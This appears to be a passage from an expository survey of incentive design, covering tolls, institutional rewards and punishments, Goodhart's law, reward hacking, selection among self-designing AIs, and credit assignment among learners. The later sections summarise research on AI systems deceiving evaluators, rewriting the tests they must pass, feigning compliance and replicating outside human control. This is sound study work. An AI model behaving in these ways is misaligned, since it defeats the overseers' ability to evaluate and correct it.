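Drivers are no better off at this point if the planner keeps the money. Those on the narrow road drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, while those on the wide road still drive for an hour. The toll raises the equivalent of a quarter of an hour per driver, averaged over both roads, and sharing it equally among all drivers lowers each one's total cost to the equivalent of three quarters of an hour. In a large population, the refund does not affect anyone's choice of road, because no driver can noticeably change its size.

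### Why the population climbs towards higher welfare

The proof that this works from any starting point relies on a potential function, which assigns a number to each state of the population. The function's slope in the direction of each action equals the payoff of that action, so if individuals tend to move towards actions with higher payoffs, the function's value increases.

Let x and y be the shares of drivers on the narrow and wide roads, and let welfare W be minus the average travel time:

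W = −x² − y.

The slope of W with respect to x is −2x, the payoff on the narrow road after the toll. The slope with respect to y is −1, the payoff on the wide road. The toll therefore makes welfare the potential function. Under the replicator equation, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), so welfare changes at the rate x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)², which is never negative.

The road example has a potential function even without the toll, −x²/2 − y, which is highest when everyone takes the narrow road. Selfish drivers therefore move toward that outcome, even though it does not maximize their total welfare.

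The planner can set the toll without knowing what drivers want, because it depends only on traffic and delays. Suppose there is only the narrow road, drivers can stay at home, and the values they place on the trip are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a toll, half of them drive, and welfare (total value minus total delay) is 1/8. With a toll of x, where x is the fraction who drive, only those who value the trip at more than 2x drive. Traffic settles at a third, which is the optimum, and welfare rises to 1/6. To choose the right fixed toll in advance, the planner would need to know how the values are distributed.

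Once traffic has settled, the planner can fix the toll at its current level, and Sandholm proves that traffic will return to the efficient pattern after any disturbance. In the two-road example, the fixed toll is 1/2. But the planner cannot remove the toll, because everyone would return to the narrow road. If the number of drivers is fixed, the planner can avoid taking money from them overall, for example by charging 1/4 on the narrow road and paying 1/4 to each driver on the wide one.

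*Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) extends the result to problems such as pollution and crowded computer networks. An agent's payoff has a common part, which depends on its action and on what others do, and a private part, which depends only on its action and its own tastes. The planner knows the common part and charges each agent for the externality its action currently creates. Total utility is then the potential function, whatever the agents' tastes. At equilibrium, agents pay what they would pay under VCG, without having to report anything.

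### What the result requires

Sandholm's result holds for a broad class of adjustment processes. Growth in the use of strategies must be positively correlated with their payoffs, and the population must keep changing until it reaches an equilibrium. The replicator equation violates the second requirement when a strategy is absent, but the result still holds if every strategy is present at the start. The planner must also measure the externality correctly, and each agent must be too small to influence the price.

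If a game has no potential function, payoffs can make a population cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, where a winner gains 1 and a loser loses 1, none of the three moves is evolutionarily stable. Paper players replace rock players, scissors players replace paper players, and rock players replace scissors players. This cycle never ends under the replicator equation. It stops if the planner charges each move its current externality. Rock players win exactly what their opponents lose, so the charge equals the rock players' winnings. The same holds for the other moves, so every move earns zero after the charge.

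This works only if the charge varies. The usual approach to pricing externalities, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, fixes each charge at its value in the efficient state. If the planner treats an even mix of the three moves as the efficient state, each fixed charge is zero and the cycle continues. More generally, Sandholm points out that fixed prices can make the efficient state an equilibrium without ensuring that the population reaches it.

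Variable prices ensure that welfare rises, but welfare may stop at a local maximum. Sandholm rules this out by requiring total common payoffs to be concave, which means roughly that each additional user of an action adds less to the total than the one before. This is often true of congestion and pollution, but not of the stag hunt, where stag hunters are more useful to one another the more of them there are.

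When a fraction x of the population hunts stag, the average payoff in the stag hunt is 4x² + 3(1 − x). It has one peak at all hare, where it is 3, and a higher one at all stag, where it is 4. Hunting stag has an externality of 4x, the benefit it gives others, so the planner pays each stag hunter that amount. Stag hunters then earn 8x, and the threshold above which stag hunting spreads falls from 3/4 to 3/8. A population that starts with a tenth hunting stag still ends up at all hare. To move it to all stag, the planner would have to pay more than the externality for a while, which would require knowing that a higher peak exists.

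Chance can also carry a population from a lower peak to a higher one. In *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, Sandholm (2005) studies a finite population whose members usually, but not always, choose the action with the higher payoff. In the long run, the population spends most of its time at the highest point of the potential function. Without payments, a potential function for the stag hunt is 2x² + 3(1 − x), where x is the share hunting stag. It is highest when everyone hunts hare, which fits Skyrms's report that noisy populations spend almost all their time hunting hare. With externality payments, the potential function is the average payoff, which is highest when everyone hunts stag. A large population may still take a very long time to get there, because enough members must deviate by chance at the same time.

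Rewarding benefits also costs more than taxing harms. Lahkar and Mukherjee (2019) apply externality pricing to a public good, which everyone can contribute to and everyone benefits from. The population converges to the efficient level of contributions, but the planner runs a deficit because it pays contributors instead of collecting tolls.

### What incentives cost in a finite population

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population, so it leaves out chance. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) studies finite populations of N individuals who either cooperate or defect. An outside institution acts as the designer, adding θ to every cooperator's payoff or subtracting θ from every defector's.

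At each step, one individual compares itself with another and copies it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the other individual's payoff minus its own. The parameter β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, the probability is a half whatever the payoffs, and as β grows, individuals almost always copy those who earn more. New strategies appear so rarely that everyone is usually doing the same thing. Now and then a single mutant appears, and its strategy either dies out or takes over before the next mutant arrives.

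Duong and colleagues calculate how large θ must be for the population to spend at least a share ω of its time cooperating:

θ ≥ ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β) − Δ.

Here Δ is the average advantage of cooperators over defectors across all mixed populations. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, it is about −1.02 for 100 players. To get 90% cooperation, the institution needs a θ of about 1.04 if β is 1, but 3.2 if β is 0.01, because individuals who barely respond to payoffs need larger incentives. (The paper states that the required incentive rises with β for targets above a half, but its formula gives the opposite.)

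The stag hunt has the same Δ, so an incentive slightly above 1 makes stag the more common outcome, much less than the 2.6 needed to move an infinite population in which a tenth hunt stag at the start. The smaller incentive is enough because stag becomes risk-dominant at 1, and chance can move a finite population from hare to stag. But the formula gives only the long-run share of time spent at each outcome. With strong selection, a population of hare hunters may take extremely long to switch to stag.

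To find the expected cost of incentives, Duong and colleagues start with one mutant in an otherwise uniform population. They calculate the average number of steps the population spends with each possible number of cooperators before one strategy disappears, multiply each average by what the institution pays per step with that many cooperators, and add up the results. The expected cost is a weighted average of the totals for the two possible starting points, a cooperator among defectors and a defector among cooperators.

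The table shows the results for 10 players in the prisoner's dilemma, assuming the institution spends θ to change one player's payoff by θ.

| Selection | Cost of reward | Cost of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 283θ | 283θ |
| Very strong, θ too small to favour cooperation | 11θ | 100θ |
| Very strong, θ large enough to favour cooperation | 100θ | 11θ |

Under very strong selection, a mutant with the less successful strategy is bound to die out, but the population changes in only 9 of every 100 steps on average, so the mutant lasts about 11 steps. If the mutant is a defector among nine cooperators, the institution can punish one player or reward nine, so punishment is cheaper by a factor of N − 1 (here nine) once the incentive is large enough to work. Reward is cheaper when the incentive is too small to work, which is little reason to choose it. An institution that knows the composition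 of the population can always target the smaller group, and then pays about 11θ in both cases.

These totals include only what the institution spends while the population is mixed. When everyone cooperates, rewarding all ten players would cost another 10θ per step, while the threat of punishment would cost nothing. Counting this would strengthen the case for punishment. But the calculation also ignores the harm to those punished and assumes that the institution can identify them.

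The cost can fall as θ rises. When Duong and colleagues simulated the prisoner's dilemma with strong selection, the cost rose, fell sharply and then rose again. An incentive that roughly cancels the advantage of defection leaves the two strategies evenly matched, so they coexist for a long time and the institution keeps paying. A somewhat larger incentive can cost less in total because one strategy takes over sooner. In the stag hunt, the cost rose to a peak and then fell to a fairly stable level. In the hawk–dove game, where aggressive and peaceful players compete for a resource and each type does best when rare, the cost of reward kept rising.

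Duong and colleagues also consider a collective-risk game, often used as a model of climate policy. Groups of five form at random, and each member decides whether to give up a tenth of their money. If fewer than two contribute, then with probability r everyone loses their remaining money, so a player's contribution affects the risk only if exactly one other member contributes. An incentive slightly larger than the contribution favours cooperation in every mixed population, and under very strong selection punishment is again cheaper by a factor of N − 1. When r is higher, the cost rises and falls more sharply as θ changes.

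### When agents can opt out

Reward often works better than punishment if agents can avoid being punished. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models pairs of firms that choose between a more and a less profitable technology. The two firms earn the most in total if they choose different technologies. Before choosing, they can agree to do this, with the firm that gets the more profitable technology compensating the other. Firms may refuse to join the agreement, or join and then break it.

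The institution has a fixed budget per firm. In simulations with 100 firms, when it spent the whole budget on enforcing agreements, rewarding firms that complied produced more coordination than punishing those that did not. Reward also attracts firms to agreements, whereas punishment gives them a reason to stay out. Stronger selection increased the advantage of reward at most levels of competition.

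Ogbo and colleagues' results are less uniform than their conclusion that reward is consistently better. When the institution also spent part of the budget on rewarding firms for joining, whether reward or punishment worked better depended on the payoffs. In one version of the game, reward raised the frequency of coordination by up to 0.31 more than punishment did, though punishment was ahead by up to 0.11 for some budgets. In the other version, punishment was usually slightly ahead. Paying firms to join reduces the deterrent effect of punishment, which may explain why the advantage of reward is less reliable when joining is rewarded.

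### Supporting peers who reward or punish

An institution can also support agents who punish or reward one another. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds two strategies to the prisoner's dilemma, peer punishers and peer rewarders, both of whom cooperate. Punishers also give up ε of their own payoff to take δ from each defector they meet, and rewarders give up ε to add δ to the payoff of each cooperator they meet.

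Punishers and rewarders both earn less than plain cooperators, who benefit from the punishments and rewards without providing them. If a share y of a large, randomly mixing population defects, punishers earn εy less than plain cooperators, and rewarders earn ε(1 − y) less. Punishers earn more than plain cooperators if they receive a subsidy above εy. For example, if ε is 0.6 and half the population defects, the subsidy must be above 0.3.

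Nguyen and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each of whom played against four neighbours and sometimes copied one of them. Cooperation was highest when the institution paid punishers and rewarders but not plain cooperators. Paying only plain cooperators did no better than paying nobody, and adding them to the recipients reduced cooperation. Cooperation also needed strong peer discipline to survive. When ε was 0.6, cooperation nearly disappeared at δ values of 0.4 and 1, whichever players the institution paid, but some survived when δ was 3.

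In the randomly mixing population, by contrast, a subsidy of 1 for plain cooperators drew most starting populations towards cooperation. The size of the subsidy probably explains much of the difference. The equilibria that Nguyen and colleagues report for that population imply that the subsidy exactly cancelled the gain from defecting. On the grid, a defector gained 2 against a cooperator, so a subsidy of 1 offset only half of that gain. The grid results therefore show only that an inadequate subsidy is ineffective.

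Penalties increased cooperation on the grid only when defectors were among those penalised. Penalising peer punishers, as a state might do to discourage vigilantes, nearly eliminated cooperation. Because players copy one another based on payoff differences, taking 1 from defectors should affect behaviour in the same way as giving 1 to all three kinds of cooperator, although the two policies differ in who bears the cost.

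Peer punishment increased cooperation the most, but peer reward was better for welfare, measured as total payoffs minus what the institution spent. With ε = 0.6 and δ = 3, each act of punishment lowers the two players' combined payoff by 3.6, while each act of reward raises it by 2.4. Yet paying only rewarders barely changed how many players cooperated. A designer who judged policies only by the number of cooperators would support punishers and overlook how much punishment lowers payoffs.

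## Theory of what happens when the incentive is only a proxy

Most of the designers discussed so far could see and reward exactly what they wanted. The road planner, for example, charged drivers for the delay they caused. More often, a designer has to reward a proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart, for whom Goodhart's law is named, warned in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

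### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the target plus random error, so a high score usually reflects some luck. Suppose a designer tests trading programs and copies the top scorer. If quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, luck accounts on average for half of a program's lead over the mean score. The top scorer among 10 programs will score about 2.2 above the mean but be only 1.1 better in quality. The top scorer among 1,000 will score about 4.6 above the mean and be 2.3 better. Testing more programs still helps, but it also increases how much the winner's score overstates its quality.

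Pushing a measure too far can have worse results if very large gaps between the measure and the goal are fairly common. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the distribution of these gaps determines whether more pressure is merely useless or harms the goal.

In the extremal variant, pressure moves the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose a designer has several teams of software agents, and the teams that exchange more messages solve more problems. If the designer keeps copying the teams that exchange the most messages, the agents may end up spending all their time reading messages. The relationship held only at the message volumes the designer had observed.

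In the causal variant, acting on the proxy changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal that made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which a language model's longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information. Rewarding length may produce longer answers that are no better. Many agents acting on the same measurement can have a similar effect. If every power company builds windmills where the wind is strongest, the windmills slow the wind, and the old measurements no longer predict how much power a site will yield.

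In the adversarial variant, other agents have goals of their own. Suppose a lender approves applicants with high credit scores, and a broker inflates the scores of whoever pays it most. The lender's approvals then favour those customers. Manheim and Garrabrant connect such cases with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it.

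Paying agents to raise the proxy gives them a direct reason to look for ways of raising it that the designer overlooked. They use these ways because they are easier than doing what the designer wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant call such failures cobra effects, after a story about colonial India that may not be true. In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

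### Failures that need several parties

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends this classification to failures in which agents harm their own interests because of what other agents do. Manheim calls the first kind accidental steering. In one of his toy models, each agent sees only its own output, but everyone's payoff depends on the total. The payoff rises with total output up to a threshold, then collapses.

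Overfishing is an example. Suppose four fleets share a fish population that collapses if they catch more than 100 tonnes in total. If each catches 20 tonnes, the total is 80 and the fish survive. If each raises its catch to 30, every fleet catches 50% more, but the total is 120 and the population collapses. If only one fleet had made that change, the total would have been 90 and the fish would have survived. Manheim's other example is a pair of simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept reacting to each other until an ordinary biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars.

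Agents can also fail to coordinate even when their goals are compatible. Research groups whose work benefits everyone may put so much effort into competing for a fixed pool of grants that the wasted effort outweighs the value of the funded research.

Manheim's other three kinds involve an opponent. The opponent may exploit weaknesses in how another agent sees the world, for example by making trades that trick trading programs into buying. It may supply false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hide true evidence. It may take control of the computer an agent runs on and change the agent's reward.

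Manheim's models are deliberately simple and don't indicate how common each failure is. But they show why a designer cannot rely on testing agents one at a time. A pricing program that behaves sensibly against fixed competitors may drive prices to absurd levels when it competes with a similar program.

### Paying for one task out of two

Proxies can do damage even when nobody cheats and the measurements are perfect. In a 1991 paper on multitask incentives, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If the tasks compete for a worker's time or attention, paying more for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest.

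For example, suppose a repair worker chooses how many repairs to do, q, and how much care to take, c. The value of the work is q × c. The employer can count repairs but cannot observe care, so it pays a bonus of p per repair. The worker also takes some pride in both, and chooses q and c to maximise

(3 + p)q + 3c − q²/2 − c²/2 − qc/2.

The squared terms make each additional unit of either kind of effort more tiring than the last. The last term means that doing more repairs also makes care more tiring, and vice versa. The worker's best choices are q = 2 + 4p/3 and c = 2 − 2p/3, as long as the bonus p is at most 3.

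| Bonus per repair | Repairs | Care | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, but a bonus of 1.5 does no better than none, and a bonus of 3 triples the number of repairs while making them worthless. Holmström and Milgrom show that the best bonus can be zero, for instance when both tasks are essential and the worker doesn't mind how it divides its effort between them. Any bonus for one task then draws all the effort away from the other.

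The result depends on the tasks competing. If doing one made the other easier, a bonus for the measured task would increase work on both. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that employers group easily measured tasks into jobs with strong incentives and the rest into jobs with weak ones. A designer of software agents could do the same, but cannot separate a repair from the care taken over it.

### Defining reward hacking

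Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, with later rewards discounted, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

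A pair of functions is hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and unhackable if no change does. In the repair example, six careless repairs score higher than two careful ones on the number of repairs but lower on the value of the work.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom but 0 to the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair of true and proxy rewards is unhackable. The proxy score may not rise when the result improves, but the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

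Even the first proxy fails if the robot can clean each room with any probability. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else earns 1 under both functions. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 under the proxy, but its work is worth 1.9 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If every small adjustment of some policy is available, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the available policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Each reward function therefore has one direction of steepest increase in the space of possible behaviour. Unless two functions share that direction, some small step raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.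 Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, because small adjustments remain available there too.

With finitely many policies, a useful unhackable proxy can exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this part of the result by adding a condition that the original proof used without stating. The policies' visit counts, which record how often they take each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or as all equal. The paper also shows that an agent that plans with a wrong model of its environment can prefer the worse of two policies even if it has the correct reward, and that this is essentially unavoidable with a large enough set of policies.

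These theorems show that a bad change exists, but Skalse and colleagues stress that training may never find it. Their definition also counts harmless reversals. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would rank solving climate change below washing dishes, but the robot is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what designers worry about. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the base policy is the repair worker's behaviour without a bonus, and the number of repairs correlates with value under that policy. A bonus of 3 then causes reward hacking, but a bonus of 0.75 does not. Under the definition of Skalse and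 colleagues, the proxy is hackable whatever the size of the bonus.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to what they call proxy compression. An evaluator reduces many human concerns to a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. Training then pushes the model towards whatever earns a high score most easily. As evaluators and models adapt to each other, they may also settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

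The survey distinguishes four levels of exploitation, which differ in what the model exploits:

- superficial features, such as length or flattery;
- gaps in what the evaluator checks, as when a model guesses an answer and invents the reasoning;
- the evaluator's own biases;
- the surrounding system, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it has to pass.

Wang and colleagues call reward hacking inevitable, which is a stronger claim than any that Skalse and colleagues prove. The hypothesis Wang and colleagues propose is better read as a way of organising observations than as a theorem.

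### What selection changes

Selection can exploit a proxy without any agent trying to. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Let z be the trait, f fitness and f̄ average fitness. In the form used by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the equation is

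change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z),

where z′ is the expected value of the trait among a parent's offspring. The second average counts each parent in proportion to its fitness.

The first term is the effect of selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. The second is the effect of imperfect copying, which is zero if offspring resemble their parents on average.

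For example, suppose half of a population of trading programs have a risk level of 3 and a fitness of 3, while the other half have a risk level of 1 and a fitness of 1. The average risk level is 2. Three-quarters of the offspring have high-risk parents, so selection alone would raise the average to 2.5. But if each offspring's risk level is 0.8 lower than its parent's, the average falls to 1.7, even though selection favours risk.

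When a designer selects on a proxy, the target property changes according to its covariance with fitness. This covariance need not reflect a causal connection, and it describes only the current population. Selecting on a proxy may improve the target for ten generations and then stop doing so if selection has used up the variation that linked the two.

If the trait is fitness itself and copying is perfect, the equation implies that average fitness rises by Var(f)/f̄ per generation, which cannot be negative. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. It assumes that each type's fitness is fixed, so it doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone's payoff falls as selection spreads defectors.

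### Traits that move together

A designer who selects on one trait may change others as well. In a 1983 paper, the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold derived a rule for several traits at once:

change in average traits = covariance matrix × selection gradient.

The covariance matrix describes how much heritable variation each trait has and how strongly the traits vary together. The selection gradient measures each trait's effect on relative fitness when the other traits stay constant.

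Suppose a designer wants software agents that are less aggressive but show just as much initiative. Each trait has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so aggressive agents tend to show more initiative. The designer selects against aggression with a gradient of −0.5 and ignores initiative. In one generation,

- aggression changes by 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5;
- initiative changes by 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4.

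Initiative falls almost as fast as aggression, although it has no effect of its own on fitness. To keep initiative constant, the designer has to select for it with a gradient of +0.4, which cancels the change of −0.4. But this also raises aggression by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so aggression now falls by only 0.18, nearly two-thirds less than before.

The designer also has to know that initiative matters and be able to measure it. The rule is most reliable over a few generations, because selection and mutation can change the covariances. The two traits might be linked because the same part of a program affects both, so they need not compete for anything, as the traits in the repair example do.

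### AI systems that design their successors

The matrix rule assumes that offspring resemble their parents, which may not be true of AI systems that design their own successors. Researchers disagree about how much natural selection will shape such systems, but Harris works out what would happen if it did.

In Harris's model, humans control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive, while the programs determine what those descendants are. Because an AI might redesign itself completely in one generation, he replaces the small, reversible steps of biological mutation with an endlessly branching tree of designs. A population moves along the branches and never returns to an earlier program.

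In this model, fitness can fall towards zero, whatever humans reward, if every program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself. Long-run success depends on a program's whole line of descendants. A program with a fitness of 10 whose descendants all have a fitness of 1 will have 10 descendants in every later generation. But a program with a fitness of 2 that always copies itself will have 16 descendants after four generations, and that number will keep doubling.

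Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. He calls the second condition η-locking.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2. Unlocked programs can multiply by at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per generation, because at least a tenth of their offspring are locked. Once a program with a fitness of 1.95 appears, its locked copies multiply by 1.95 per generation and eventually outnumber all programs with a fitness below 1.9. The same argument applies to any fitness level below 2. Locking preserves each success while the unlocked programs keep searching for better designs, but in the long run almost all programs are locked copies that design nothing new.

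However, high fitness does not guarantee safety. Unfit programs become rare but may never disappear, and even a rare program could cause a catastrophe. Fitness may also depend on the wrong things. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. If the two evolve independently and his other conditions hold, both reach their maximum. This holds even if capability contributes up to 10 and deception at most 0.1, because a program that maximizes both still has the highest total.

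The assumption of independence matters here. If deception took resources away from capability, the most successful program might have little or none of it.

### Would objective criteria help?

Harris suggests replacing human judgment with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. He argues that selection would then no longer favour programs that deceive human evaluators, though he accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the task.

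The multitask result suggests a drawback to replacing human evaluators with an automated test. Evaluators may notice qualities that the test misses, and once the test replaces them, programs that sacrifice those qualities for a higher score will leave more descendants. Similarly, an employer who stopped listening to customers' opinions and paid only by the number of repairs would no longer reward workers for charming customers, but would also stop rewarding them for care. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends on how easily programs can fool the evaluators and how much of the target the test leaves out.

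Weakening an incentive offers less protection under selection than it does with the repair worker. A small bonus makes the worker only slightly less careful, because pride still motivates them too. In Harris's model, a quality that doesn't contribute to fitness has no such protection. Halving all the differences in fitness would slow selection, but the same programs would eventually win.

Deception may also persist after the reward for it is removed. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive people and game oversight more generally. If the tendencies to exploit tests and to deceive people are correlated, selection on test scores will increase both, just as selection against aggression reduced initiative. Harris's model excludes this possibility by assuming that capability and deception evolve independently.

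Objective criteria therefore seem most useful where a test covers nearly everything that matters and programs cannot tamper with it. Human judgment could still be a separate check, but if people shut down the programs that fail it, selection will again favor programs that pass the check.

Keeping human judgment and punishing failure more severely can also backfire. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model four types of AI system. Self-directed systems use all their resources to replicate. Compliant systems give up 10% of their growth to help humans, display systems give up 15% to appear compliant without complying, and escape systems give up 20% to replicate outside human control. Humans reduce the growth of any system they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge a tenth of the self-directed and compliant systems. The table gives growth as a share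 of what a self-directed system would achieve without penalties.

| Reduction in growth when penalised | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

With a penalty of 10%, self-direction brings the highest reward. At 30%, compliance does, but at 90% display does, because humans sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake and never catch those that only pretend to comply. Compliance brings the highest reward only for penalties between about 12% and 56%. If humans never penalised compliant systems by mistake, this range would have no upper limit in this example. Better evaluation would therefore make strong penalties safer, provided that complying still took less effort than pretending to.

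### How slowly selection reaches its end state

A designer may not see for a long time what its incentives favour. Lo and Zhao prove that when the best type starts out rarer than a rival, the expected number of generations until it catches up is at least

ln(1/z)/d,

where z is its initial number divided by the rival's and d is its advantage in average log growth per generation. If it starts with a thousandth of the rival's numbers and grows about 1% faster, this comes to roughly 690 generations.

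Lo and Zhao also simulated populations of AI systems after humans stop penalising self-direction. Each system inherits a probability of acting in ways that help humans, and humans still give some help in return. The simulations assume 50 AI generations per human generation, and the parameters are presented as illustrations, not forecasts. In three scenarios, the average share of helpful behaviour stayed at or above 0.87 throughout the first human generation, although selection would eventually reduce it to 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. The median time to come within 0.05 of these values ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. In the scenario that ends at 0.20, the human population needs a share of at least a third to sustain itself, but someone inspecting the systems after the first 50 AI generations would have found the share far above that.

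## Simulations of how to divide reward among cooperating learners

When a designer owns all the agents in a system, rewards are just numbers that the agents' learning algorithms are built to increase, so the designer can hand out any amount without giving up anything of value. But the designer still has to turn the team's single objective into a reward for each agent, and the team learns much more from some ways of doing this than from others.

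### The credit-assignment problem

Suppose a hundred robots search a disaster area, and the designer scores the team by how much ground it covers. The simplest reward for each robot is the team's score. But each robot contributes only about 1% of that score, and the other ninety-nine are changing their behaviour at the same time, so a rise in the score doesn't show whether any one robot helped. Working out which agent deserves credit for a shared result is called the credit-assignment problem.

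The designer could instead reward each robot only for the ground it covers. A robot would then quickly learn which of its actions earn reward, but it might also learn to search places its teammates have already searched.

An individual reward therefore has to be both aligned and sensitive, the terms used in *Fitness Shaping For Multiple Teams* (Cook and Tumer, 2022). A reward is aligned if an agent that raises its own reward also raises the team objective, and sensitive if it depends mostly on the agent's own actions. The team's score is aligned but not very sensitive. The local reward for a robot's own coverage is sensitive, but raising it often fails to raise the team objective.

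### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, consider large systems that have little or no central control but do have a function that rates how well the whole system performs. Their approach led to the difference reward, which pays each agent the team's value minus what that value would be without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

Here G is the team objective, z describes what all the agents do, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation with agent i removed.

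Suppose three robots can observe three sites worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and each site counts only once however many robots observe it. Robots 1 and 2 are both at the 10-point site and robot 3 is at the 6-point site, so the team scores 16. Without robot 1 it would still score 16, so robot 1's difference reward is 0. If robot 1 moves to the 4-point site, the team scores 20 and robot 1's difference reward is 4.

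| Reward given to robot 1 | Stays at the 10-point site | Moves to the 4-point site |
|---|---|---|
| Local (value of its own site) | 10 | 4 |
| Team score | 16 | 20 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 4 |

The local reward keeps robot 1 where it is useless. The team score and the difference reward both favour moving, but the difference reward is much less noisy. If robot 3 leaves the 6-point site just as robot 1 moves, the team score falls from 16 to 14, which makes robot 1's move look like a mistake, but robot 1's difference reward is still 14 − 10 = 4.

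The difference reward has the same form as an agent's gain under the VCG mechanism, and it is aligned for the same reason. Robot 1 cannot affect the amount subtracted, so any change in its action changes its reward by exactly as much as it changes the team's score.

Alignment only concerns one agent changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. Robots 1 and 2 both receive 0 at the 10-point site, so both have a reason to leave. If they both move to the 4-point site, the team's score drops to 10 and each still receives 0. They have to learn by trial and error which of them should move.

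### Comparing the three rewards

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compared local, team and difference rewards on a simulated beach with five sections and 100 agents. Each agent starts on one of two sections and can stay or move one section left or right. A section with x agents is worth x·e^(−x/7), which is highest with seven agents and close to zero with a large crowd. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a total of about 10.3. An even spread of 20 agents per section gives only 5.7.

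An agent in the crowd of 72 has a local reward of about 0.002. If it moves to a section with seven agents, its local reward rises to 2.55, even though the move makes that section slightly worse. With local rewards, agents therefore keep leaving the crowd until the good sections are crowded too. The difference reward is about −0.0003 for staying and −0.024 for moving, so the agent does better to stay.

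The agents used Q-learning, in which a learner estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Devlin and colleagues trained them for 20,000 episodes and repeated the experiment 30 times. Agents with local rewards performed poorly, those that received the team score did significantly better, and those with difference rewards did better still.

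The ranking changed in a second test, where four agents explored a grid with a site near each corner. One site was worth 5 and the others 1 each, and only the best observation of each site counted. Local rewards did as well as difference rewards on a 10-by-10 grid, and significantly better on a 100-by-100 grid where actions also failed 5% of the time.

Devlin and colleagues explain that agents on the grid are less likely to work against each other than agents on the beach, and that a local reward makes it very clear to each agent which of its actions were rewarded. The difference reward can also be less informative at first, because an agent gets nothing for approaching a site if a teammate already has a better view of it. The agent may therefore take longer to learn that sites are worth approaching. The difference reward seems most useful when agents often get in each other's way, as they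 do on the beach.

The designer also has to know what the team would have achieved without each agent. In the beach simulation, a formula gives the answer. In other systems, the designer has to estimate it or run extra simulations.

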